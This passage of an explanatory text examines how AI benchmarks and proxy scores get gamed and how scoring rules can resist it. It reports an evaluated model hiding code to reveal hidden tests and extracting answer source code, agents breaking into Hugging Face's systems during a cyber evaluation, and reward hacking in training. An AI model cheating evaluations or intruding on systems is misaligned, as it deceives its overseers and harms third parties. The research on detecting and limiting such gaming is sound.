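The most direct way to prepare a model for a benchmark is to train it on the test questions. Developers of the leading models rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders struggle to prove that a model was trained this way. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place.

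A benchmark can be modeled as an election in which each task is a voter who ranks the models. Training a model on a task amounts to bribing that voter to move the model up. Voting theorists call this shift bribery, because the briber shifts one candidate while the others keep their relative order. In this version, a bribe costs the same however far the candidate moves, so the developer may as well push the model to the top of the ranking on every task used for training.

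The number of task scores a cheater must manipulate depends on how the benchmark combines them. Suppose a benchmark averages scores over ten tasks, and the leader averages 0.80 while a challenger averages 0.70. The challenger needs one more point in total to tie. If it scores 0.5 on each of two hard tasks, raising both scores to 1.0 is enough.

Now suppose the leaderboard uses the mean win rate, which is the share of models that a model matches or beats, averaged over the tasks. On every task, the leader has a win rate of 0.95 and the challenger has 0.60. Training on one task raises the challenger's win rate there by 0.40 and lowers the leader's by at most 0.01. The gap summed over the ten tasks is 3.5, so the developer has to train on nine of them to take the lead. Training on the two hard tasks no longer gains more than training on the others, because the other models also score low on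 them and the challenger overtakes no more rivals there than on other tasks.

Gordienko and colleagues calculated this for every model on two real benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard had 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, and MMLU had 57 subjects and 22 models. The table shows how many tasks the median model needed to reach first place.

| Aggregation rule | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 tasks (54%) | 16 subjects (28%) |
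| Median | 12 tasks (50%) | 23 subjects (40%) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 tasks (50%) | 29 subjects (51%) |
| Mean win rate | 22 tasks (92%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |

The median model's developer has little hope of first place anyway, but close competitors need to train on far fewer tasks to reach it. On BIG-Bench Hard, about 44 models could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer under the arithmetic mean, and about 22 could under the mean win rate. On MMLU, the figures were three models and one. These counts include the current leader, which needs no training, so no challenger on MMLU could reach the top this way under the mean win rate. The MMLU figures are very uncertain, however, because they come from only 22 models.

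Cheating is probably harder in practice than in the model, which assumes that training always produces a perfect score and never harms performance on other tasks, and that rival developers do nothing. Training on leaked questions may help only partly and may make an agent worse at other tasks. Assuming perfect scores probably also exaggerates the difference between the rules. If training raises the score on a hard task only from 0.5 to 0.8, the challenger loses 40% of its gain under the arithmetic mean, but it keeps its whole gain in win rate as long as no rival scores above 0.8.

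Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the mean win rate. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. This result offers little protection against gaming, because it concerns the hardest cases and real benchmarks are small. With 24 tasks there are about 17 million possible sets, and an ordinary computer can check them all. The researchers found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard optimisation software. A developer could also skip the search and train on every task.

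The mean win rate also has a drawback: the order of two models can depend on which others are on the list. The evaluation suite HELM originally used the mean win rate, and adding Llama-2 to it changed the order of the models ranked above Llama-2. In 2025 its newer leaderboard, HELM Capabilities, used a mean score instead, partly for this reason. Under the mean win rate, a developer who finds it too expensive to train on 22 tasks might still gain from entering a few extra models.

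### Publishing the best of several attempts

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena users write their own prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the more helpful one. The site turns the votes into ratings on an Elo-like scale. Developers have no fixed list of questions to train on, but they can still tune their models to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

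*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, found that the Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

Such a gain can come from luck or from real differences between the versions. Under the Elo formula, a rating based on v votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 347/√v points. After 3,000 votes that is about 6 points, so the highest-rated of ten identical versions would look about 10 points better than it is. If the ten scores follow a normal distribution, a gain of 100 points requires them to have a standard deviation of about 65. Luck alone would produce that much spread only with fewer than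 30 votes per version, so most of the simulated gain seems to come from voters preferring some versions to others. New votes after release would remove the effect of luck but not of this preference, which may or may not reflect better answers.

According to Stanford HAI (2026), Anthropic led the Arena in March 2026 with 1,503 points, ahead of xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. Just 10 more points by luck would have put xAI or Google first. The differences in quality are small, since Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of the votes between the two.

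Ion Stoica, one of the Arena's founders, told TechCrunch that the study contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. The organisation said that it invited every developer to submit more models, and that developers who submitted fewer tests than others weren't being treated unfairly. This answers the complaint about access, but the statistical problem remains. If every developer published the best of ten results, the ranking might be fair, but all the scores would still be too high.

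The version of a model that customers get may not be the one that earned the published score. In April 2025 Meta announced that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on the Arena, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. When the Arena tested the released version, it ranked about 32nd.

### Agents that cheat during the test

A developer can be entirely honest and still have a model that games the test by itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete. It gives the model software tasks that take people from a few minutes to many hours, and fits a curve such as

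p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows that ways to game a proxy exist for nearly every proxy, but not that a model will find and use them, as Sol did.

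Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats these runs. If METR counts them as failures, as it usually does, the estimate is about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). If it discards them, the estimate is 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and if it counts them as successes, over 270 hours. As The Decoder notes, METR had earlier estimated at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so Sol ranks below that model if the runs count as failures and far above it otherwise.

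The way an evaluator scores a few cheating runs can greatly change an agent's time horizon. Suppose an agent solves 80% of one-hour tasks honestly. In 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, it solves 40 honestly, fails 35 and cheats in 25. If the evaluator counts the cheating runs as failures, the success rate on the long tasks is 40%, and the curve through the two points crosses 50% at about 8.5 hours, which is the agent's horizon. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is 53% and the horizon is about 21 hours. If the evaluator counts them as successes, the rate is 65% and the horizon is about 150 hours, far longer than any task in the test, because the curve falls so slowly. METR has little data in this range, since only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

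Someone who wants to use the agent should count cheating as failure, because the work didn't get done. But this may underestimate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without the shortcut. Discarding the cheating runs avoids biasing the score only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs removes likely failures and raises the model's score. Discarding Sol's cheating runs also left several of the most informative long tasks without any data.

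METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI supplied Sol's results on other benchmarks, and from these and the general trend METR concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Under a confidentiality agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post, but it says the review changed none of its conclusions.

How often a model cheats also depends on the wording of the task and the prompts around it, so an evaluator can raise or lower the rate by accident. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

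Agents being tested can also do harm outside the test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### One model under two test set-ups

A model takes an interactive test through a harness, the software that shows it each situation, carries out its moves and determines what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

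ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results for Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. It reached 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, this harness also preserved hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. The table shows both sets of results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

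| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter's best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best standard run.

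OpenAI had criticised the standard approach in July, about five weeks before Astra's release, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh at every move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed the conversation instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

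OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings its customers use. It has a commercial interest in this because the settings are part of its own product, but a buyer would want to know how the model performs in normal use. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare models from different developers, and thinks a future general intelligence should be able to work with it. The two harnesses measure different things, and ARC Prize now publishes both results with labels.

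Comparing scores from different harnesses can be misleading. A widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site itself had published the comparison without this caveat. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Astra's lead is still very large, but over a third of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

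### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. For each one, a model changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by paying software developers to screen an older benchmark and remove unfair problems.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 coding benchmark problems that its models had often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score only about 84%, unless its solutions happened to match details that the tests required. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, which is one way to learn those details. A higher score near the top of the leaderboard may reflect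 better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured progress in coding at this level.

The audit covered only problems that models tended to fail, so its error rate doesn't apply to the other 362 problems. The opposite flaw, a test that accepts a wrong solution, would mostly occur in problems that models pass.

### What a new version of an index changes

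Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index. The company revised the index repeatedly in the autumn of 2026, which shows how much a ranking can change while the models stay the same.

Artificial Analysis's first assessment of Astra, which OODA Loop reproduced, found "similar performance" to GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index on 4 September. Astra led Sol by 4 points on that version and came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On version 4.3, a few days later, Astra led Sol by 53 to 47 and tied with Fable 5.1 for first place.

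Version 4.3 of the index replaced two tests that together made up 15% of the score. In the new terminal test, which has a weight of 10%, agents complete technical work by typing commands. Artificial Analysis gives Astra 59.1% and Sol 39.9% on this test, which accounts for 1.9 points of Astra's six-point lead. A new test of office workflows, with a weight of 5%, adds about half a point.

Version 5 followed on 27 October. It removed two tests that each had a weight of 10%. Astra had done worse than Sol on one, a test of professional tasks, and worse than Fable 5.1 on the other, a test of scientific programming. Version 5 added a test of scientific research tasks, with a weight of 15%, on which Astra has the best score. Astra's index score rose from 53 to 57.

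Version 5 also changed the order. In late September, on version 4.3, Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second with 56, both well ahead of Astra. On version 5, Artificial Analysis still put Opus 5.5 first with 58, but Astra was second, one point behind. Opus 5.5 leads on three of the new version's nine tests, including the new coding test, which has a weight of 15%, so the change is not evidence that the company favoured OpenAI. New models soon overtook both, and in November PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65.

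Artificial Analysis made these revisions partly to prevent gaming. Tests with private questions or answers made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, and 40%, 45% and 60% in the next three versions. With version 5, the best model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. Open-weight models are those whose developers publish the parameters or have promised to. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) infers that the private tests had removed gains from training on public questions.

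That explanation is probably incomplete. ITHome itself reports that the gap was widest on two tests that don't count towards the private 60%. On one of them, a selection of difficult exam questions, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Opus 5.5 scored 68%. This test has a weight of 10%, so it alone accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. Open-weight models may be weaker at the kinds of work that the new version emphasises. Artificial Analysis could separate the two causes by comparing each model's results on public and private questions of the same type and difficulty.

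The index does avoid one weakness of min-max scaling. Its largest knowledge-work test produces Elo ratings, which could shift whenever a new model enters. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when it joins and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 with fixed end points:

(Elo − 500) / 2000.

A weak new entrant therefore can't change an older model's score the way agent S did at the refund desk. This test has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 90 Elo points adds about 0.7 points to a model's index score.

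Even one version of a model has several scores, depending on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 57 at maximum effort, 52 at medium and 43 at low. Medium is the default, so a customer who never changes the setting gets a model that scores 52. At low effort, Astra scores below Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46. A leaderboard that shows each model at its best setting therefore ranks policies that many customers don't use.

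### Comparing models that took different tests

Frequent revisions make it hard to compare a new model with an old one. A score of 57 on version 5 isn't on the same scale as a score of 53 on version 4.3, and most models from 2023 never took the current tests. The research institute Epoch AI addresses this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which isn't an average of test scores. It estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, from the formula

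score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones.

Suppose model X scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while model Y scores 70% on the medium test and 30% on a hard one. X has the higher average, 70% against 50%, but only because its tests were easier. Y did better on the one test they share. If α is 1 for all three tests and the medium test has a difficulty of 0, X has a capability of 0 and Y has a capability of about 0.85. With difficulties of about −2.2 for the easy test and 1.7 for the hard one, these values fit all four scores.

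Epoch AI's scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Artificial Analysis launched a similar Progress Index alongside version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The Progress Index puts models since November 2022 on one scale, while the Intelligence Index ranks current models.

With this method, a developer gains little by reporting only easy tests, because the formula adjusts for difficulty. Training on the test questions still raises the score, because the formula treats memorized answers like any others. The estimates are also too uncertain to establish whether GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus is more capable. Epoch AI puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 126.2 (range 120.8 to 130.1) and Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year later, at 126.5 (range 122.1 to 128.9).

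The formula also assumes that all the tests measure one underlying ability. A model that is excellent at one kind of work and mediocre at another gets a capability between the two, which is inaccurate for both. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, has the highest score of any model (67%) on the terminal test in version 5 of the Intelligence Index, but is 12 points behind the leader overall. A company that needs an agent to run its servers might reasonably choose it over every model that ranks higher.

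## Scoring rules designed to resist gaming

A weighted sum lets an agent make up for any weakness by doing enough of something else, so the simplest defence is a formula that limits this compensation. Other defences change which indicators the score includes, how far training may move a policy, or how much vendors know about the score in advance.

### Limits on compensation

The refund agent that divided 100 units of effort between resolution and explanation lost 23% of the true value when it optimized only a weighted sum that gave resolution ten times the weight. Under a geometric mean with the same weights, it puts 91 units into resolution and loses 11%, because each point of explanation adds more to the score when there is less of it. If the shop scores each agent by the lower of its two results, the agent splits its effort evenly and loses nothing.

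The minimum works this well only because the two qualities are equally valuable. If a point of resolution were worth three points of explanation, the best split would be 90 to 10, and an even split would lose about 11%. A minimum also rewards improvement only in the weakest indicator. A geometric mean rewards improvement in any indicator, but gains in one can still offset losses in another, which is why the Human Development Index could rise while people were dying earlier.

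A floor is a minimum that an agent must reach before anything else counts. Suppose the shop considers only agents that comply in at least 95% of 200 test conversations, and ranks those by success. An agent can no longer offset frequent rule-breaking by closing more cases, and small differences in compliance don't decide the order, as they would under a strict order of priorities. But vendors have no reason to go beyond 95%, and luck largely decides whether agents near the floor pass. An agent with a true compliance rate of 96% fails the test about 18% of the time, and one with a true rate of 93% passes about 17% of the time. If the vendor is allowed five attempts, the weaker agent has about a 60% chance of passing at least once.

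None of these rules protects a quality that nobody measures. If the score omits explanation, an agent that optimizes only the score will put no effort into explaining, whether the formula is a sum, a geometric mean or a minimum. The rules also don't correct false measurements. A case that the agent closed because the customer went silent still counts as a success, and an agent that fools the compliance checker still meets the compliance floor.

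### Choosing which metrics to score

An organization that tracks dozens of metrics may want to score only a few of them. *Score Design for Multi-Criteria Incentivization* (Kabra, Karzand and colleagues, 2024) shows when a small set of scores can protect all the measured metrics. Its examples come from hospital ratings. When Pacificare, an American healthcare provider, began rewarding hospitals for certain procedures in 2003, several metrics outside the scheme got worse.

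Let f be a hospital's full list of metrics and S(f) its shorter list of scores, with higher numbers better on both. The framework's main requirement is that

if S(f′) ≥ S(f) on every score, then f′ ≥ f on every metric.

A hospital then can't let any metric fall without lowering at least one score.

Whether scoring a few metrics can protect the others depends on how the metrics are related. Suppose the shop measures resolution, clarity and customer satisfaction, and satisfaction is always the average of the other two. Scoring resolution and clarity is enough, because satisfaction can't fall unless one of them does. If the shop scores resolution and satisfaction instead, clarity can fall while both scores improve. For example, if resolution rises by 2 points and satisfaction by 0.5, clarity has fallen by 1.

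A single score works only if all the metrics rise and fall together. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals' results on pneumonia deaths and COVID-19 deaths always improve together, so a rating agency can score either one. In another, a hospital can reduce pneumonia deaths only by using more antibiotics than it should, so the agency has to score both deaths and antibiotic use. In general, the agency needs at least as many scores as there are independent ways for the metrics to vary. It can sometimes reduce the number of scores by giving some metrics negative weights, but then one of a hospital's scores may fall even when the hospital improves on every metric.

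Kabra and colleagues also consider a weaker requirement, that a hospital with the best attainable scores should not be dominated on the metrics. Any weighted sum with positive weights meets this requirement, so a single score is enough. But Cross and colleagues showed that the best option under such a sum can be the undominated outcome that people like least.

The framework assumes that the metrics have exact linear relationships and that these still hold once hospitals try to improve their scores. The second assumption is less plausible, because a hospital could lower its pneumonia death rate by turning away the sickest pneumonia patients, which would do nothing for patients with COVID-19. The agency would notice that the relationship had broken down only if it kept measuring the metrics it doesn't score. The paper supports its method with proofs and small examples but doesn't test it on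 hospitals.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

If a proxy was reliable for the behaviour its designer had in mind, keeping the agent close to that behaviour is one way to keep the proxy reliable. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this idea. The definition starts from a base policy, such as the way the shop's human clerks handle refunds. A proxy is r-correlated if its reward has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves a lower true reward than the base policy.

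This definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues, under which nearly every proxy is hackable. It allows the proxy to be badly wrong about behaviour that the base policy never shows. For example, in a traffic simulation where the true goal is short journeys, average speed is a reasonable proxy as long as cars drive as people do. A program that controlled some of the cars and optimised average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but the cars on the ramps never arrived.

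To prevent this, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward during training. The agent maximises

J(π) − σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where J(π) is the policy's average proxy reward and σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy. If μ₀ is the share of the time that the base policy spends on a particular action in a particular situation, and μ is the agent's share, then χ² is the sum of (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀ over all situations and actions.

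Dividing by μ₀ makes the penalty large when the agent often does something the clerks rarely do. Suppose clerks close a case on silence in 1% of conversations and the agent does so in 20%, with its other actions reduced proportionally. Then √χ² is 1.91. If the agent instead raises the share of an ordinary action from 40% to 59%, also a change of 19 points, √χ² is 0.39. If the agent does something the clerks never do, the penalty is infinite.

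They proved that the agent's true reward is higher than the base policy's whenever

g > √(1 − r²) · √χ²,

where g is the rise in the average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations. With r at 0.8, the proxy has to rise by more than 0.23 standard deviations to justify the change in the ordinary action, but by more than 1.15 to justify closing so many cases on silence. If r is the cosine of an angle, the required gain per unit of distance is its sine. Karwowski and colleagues' rule for early stopping has the same threshold, although it measures distance differently.

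Most training of language models already penalizes leaving the starting policy, but the penalty uses the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action in each situation. Comparing choices one at a time can miss small differences whose effects accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment where the proxy overweighted the cost of insulin, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the base policy, yet patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The χ² penalty in the formula above detects this drift because it compares how often each situation occurs under the two policies.

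The table shows the true reward in five test environments, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
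| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every policy did worse than the base policy without a penalty and better with the χ² penalty, but the gains varied widely. In the traffic and glucose environments, the agent gained about 85% of what training on the true reward would have gained. In the pandemic environment, where the proxy left out the political damage from lockdowns, it gained only 11%. For the chatbot, the results from the two kinds of penalty differed by less than the spread between runs.

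These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, and a shop that could measure the true reward wouldn't need a proxy. The penalty also applies to both new ways of cheating and new ways of doing the job well. For example, if no clerk has ever phoned a customer to sort out a missing receipt, the agent can't learn to do it.

### Preparing for the worst reward

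The designer rarely knows which true reward lies behind the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore consider every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the base policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. The guaranteed improvement over the base policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then

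r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

This is the exact worst case, so it is a tighter bound than Laidlaw and colleagues'. For example, if r is 0.8, g is 1 and χ² is 1.25, it guarantees an improvement of 0.50 rather than 0.41. The robust method can choose a different policy and guarantee a larger gain. However, the two bounds become positive at the same point, so a designer can't use the robust method to prove that any more policies are better than the base policy.

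Liu and colleagues tested their method in the same five environments. Its worst-case rewards were better than the earlier method's, and its true rewards were competitive. This is partly expected, since their method trains for the worst case and the earlier one doesn't. In a more informative test, they drew 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations for the traffic and pandemic environments. The robust policies' rewards were higher on average and varied less over a wide range of correlations.

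Liu and colleagues also found that the original implementation of the earlier method undertrained the neural network that estimates how much the agent's behaviour differs from the base policy's. Some agents therefore still entered situations that the base policy never reached, although the penalty for doing so should have been infinite. Training the network longer reduced the problem. In the pandemic and glucose environments, though, the network detected no such situations for any policy, and Liu and colleagues suspect that it may have missed them.

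A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights. This rules out far-fetched rewards and shows which weights are worst for the agent. If the worst case for a refund agent puts nearly all the weight on compliance, the shop knows to check the compliance indicator. The variant lost much of its advantage when the true reward included features that the designer hadn't listed.

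Both methods need a value for r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge there is no principled way to choose it. Both also need a base policy worth staying close to. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, address cases where the available reference policy is poor. They train an agent on the proxy, pair its runs with runs from the reference policy, and ask a judge which run in each pair is better. When the judge disagrees with the proxy, their method mainly lowers the reward for the behaviour the judge rejected and leaves the rest of the proxy unchanged. They then retrain the agent and repeat the process.

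On a set of environments known for reward hacking, this method matched or beat the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons came from a formula based on the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with human judges, who may prefer behaviour that only looks good.

### Several training signals instead of one

A single reward can hide that an agent is improving in only one respect. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, keep several dimensions of quality separate for longer during training. For each prompt, a language model writes eight answers, and a second model compares every pair on three dimensions it learned from human preferences. These correspond roughly to helpfulness versus wordiness, accuracy versus fluency, and safety versus directness. On each dimension,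 answer A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, which no single score per answer can represent.

For each dimension, the method calculates how far each answer beats the other seven on average. It standardises these margins so that every dimension has the same spread within the group, then adds them using weights that depend on the prompt. A monitor tracks each dimension's share of the variation between answers. If one share grows too far beyond its starting value, the monitor reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

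On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts, an automated judge compared the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for answer length, the new model won 56.5% of the comparisons. A model trained the same way but with a single reward won 41.9% and gave longer answers. A model trained with the new method on only one dimension won 44.2%, so most of the gain came from using three dimensions. The monitor added 3.7 points after three passes through the training data and 8.7 points after five, which is consistent with hacking building up over time. On a harder benchmark, the two models won only 1.3% and 0.8% of comparisons.

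Umer and colleagues also prove that their method favours a balanced policy over one that exploits a single dimension, provided that the exploiting policy loses more on the other dimensions than it gains on that one, after weighting. But this is true of any weighted sum, and the method adds its three signals into one number before it updates the model. Its main advantages are the standardisation and the changing weights. Standardisation still doesn't guarantee equal influence, because two correlated dimensions can together outweigh a third, as in the example of the university dean.

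The experiments used one starting model and automated judges, which have their own biases. Umer and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't recover a quality that no learned dimension captures.

### Hidden and randomised criteria

Vendors find it harder to game a score if they don't know what will count toward it. In 1830 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham recommended keeping the content of civil service examinations secret so that candidates would study everything. Bevan and Hood similarly argued for more randomness in rating English hospitals. Under a published formula, some American law schools cut full-time student numbers to raise their median admission scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

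Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, modelled when such secrecy helps. Their agent works on two tasks. One is cheaper for the agent than the other, and only the agent knows which. If e₁ is effort on the cheaper task and e₂ is effort on the other, the agent's cost is

½ (e₁ + λe₂)²,

where λ is greater than 1. The principal wants balanced effort. If the pay formula is known in advance and linear in the results, the principal can't get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. A contract that rewards one kind of agent for its more expensive task is even more attractive to the other kind, which finds that task cheap.

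Suppose instead that the principal announces two formulas, each paying more for a different task, and tosses a coin to choose between them after the work is done. In the simplest case, each formula pays £1 per unit of one task and nothing for the other. If λ is 1.2, the effort that produces 10 units of the easier task could instead produce about 4.5 units of each. An agent that specialises in the easier task receives either £10 or nothing, an average of £5, while one that balances its work receives about £4.50 either way. An agent that dislikes risk enough will therefore move towards balance.

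An agent that dislikes risk will demand higher pay if the formula is randomised. Ederer and colleagues prove that a known formula is better if the principal knows which task the agent finds easier, if the agent is too tolerant of risk, or if balance between the tasks matters too little. Randomising is better when agents only slightly prefer one task to the other, when they strongly dislike risk and their results are measured accurately, or when chance affects both results in nearly the same way.

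This matters for software agents, because standard training maximises expected reward and so ignores risk. For such an agent, tossing a coin between two formulas is the same as using their average, so randomising the weights would not make it balance its effort. The vendor that builds the agent may still dislike risk, especially if it depends on one large contract. The shop could also score the agent by the lower of the two results, which rewards balance even when the agent is indifferent to risk.

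Hiding the test questions stops vendors from training agents on them, whatever the vendors' attitude to risk. But vendors can learn hidden criteria from repeated results, and replacing the criteria regularly makes scores from different years hard to compare.

Secrecy also weakens accountability. A hospital that loses a star under a secret formula can't check the calculation or show that it was unfair, and doesn't know what to improve. Outsiders can't check it either. Michael Thaddeus could challenge Columbia's rank because he knew that class sizes counted, and World Bank staff would have found it easier to favour China under a formula that nobody else could see. The coin toss largely avoids this objection because the principal publishes both formulas and the odds in advance. A shop can do the same by publishing every possible criterion, drawing the ones that count in front of witnesses, and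 releasing the calculation afterwards.

### Held-out tests and audits

A held-out test uses cases that the developer never sees. Even if the cases stay secret, the test can lose its value if the developer may submit many attempts and learn each score. Suppose the shop has 1,000 hidden cases and asks only whether a refund is due in each. A vendor submits 100 lists of random answers, which all score close to 50%, some slightly above and some slightly below by luck. The vendor reverses every list that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer for each case. The combined list scores about 60%, and with 400 submissions it would score about 69%. On new cases, either combined list would still be right only half the time.

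*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that limits what competitors learn from each submission. It shows a competitor's new score, rounded, only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. If the margin is 5 percentage points, almost none of the vendor's random lists will produce a new score, so the vendor can't tell the lucky lists from the unlucky ones. However, the leaderboard also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

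Blum and Hardt proved that such a leaderboard stays accurate even when competitors choose each submission in the light of earlier results. It also withstood practical attacks and worked well on submissions from a real competition on Kaggle, a website for machine learning contests. But a competitor can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test cases needed to keep the error below ε grows roughly in proportion to

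M / ε³,

where M is the number of accounts. Ten accounts therefore call for ten times as many cases, and halving the permitted error takes eight times as many. The shop needs to know who is behind each submission as well as limiting what each one reveals.

The Ladder doesn't help if the questions leak, if the agent breaks into the scoring program, or if the hidden cases reward the wrong behaviour. An audit can detect some of these problems because an auditor can check things the score leaves out, for example by phoning customers to ask whether they understood the decision. If an agent wrongly closes 2% of its cases and the auditor calls 100 customers at random, the chance of finding at least one wrongly closed case is 87%. If the rate is 0.2%, the chance falls to 18%, so a small audit will probably miss rare faults, even serious ones.

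Audits also need independent auditors. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied firms that check factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported that polluting factories met the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Still, it suggests that a shop should hire its own auditor instead of accepting an audit that the vendor commissioned.

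### A profile instead of a rank

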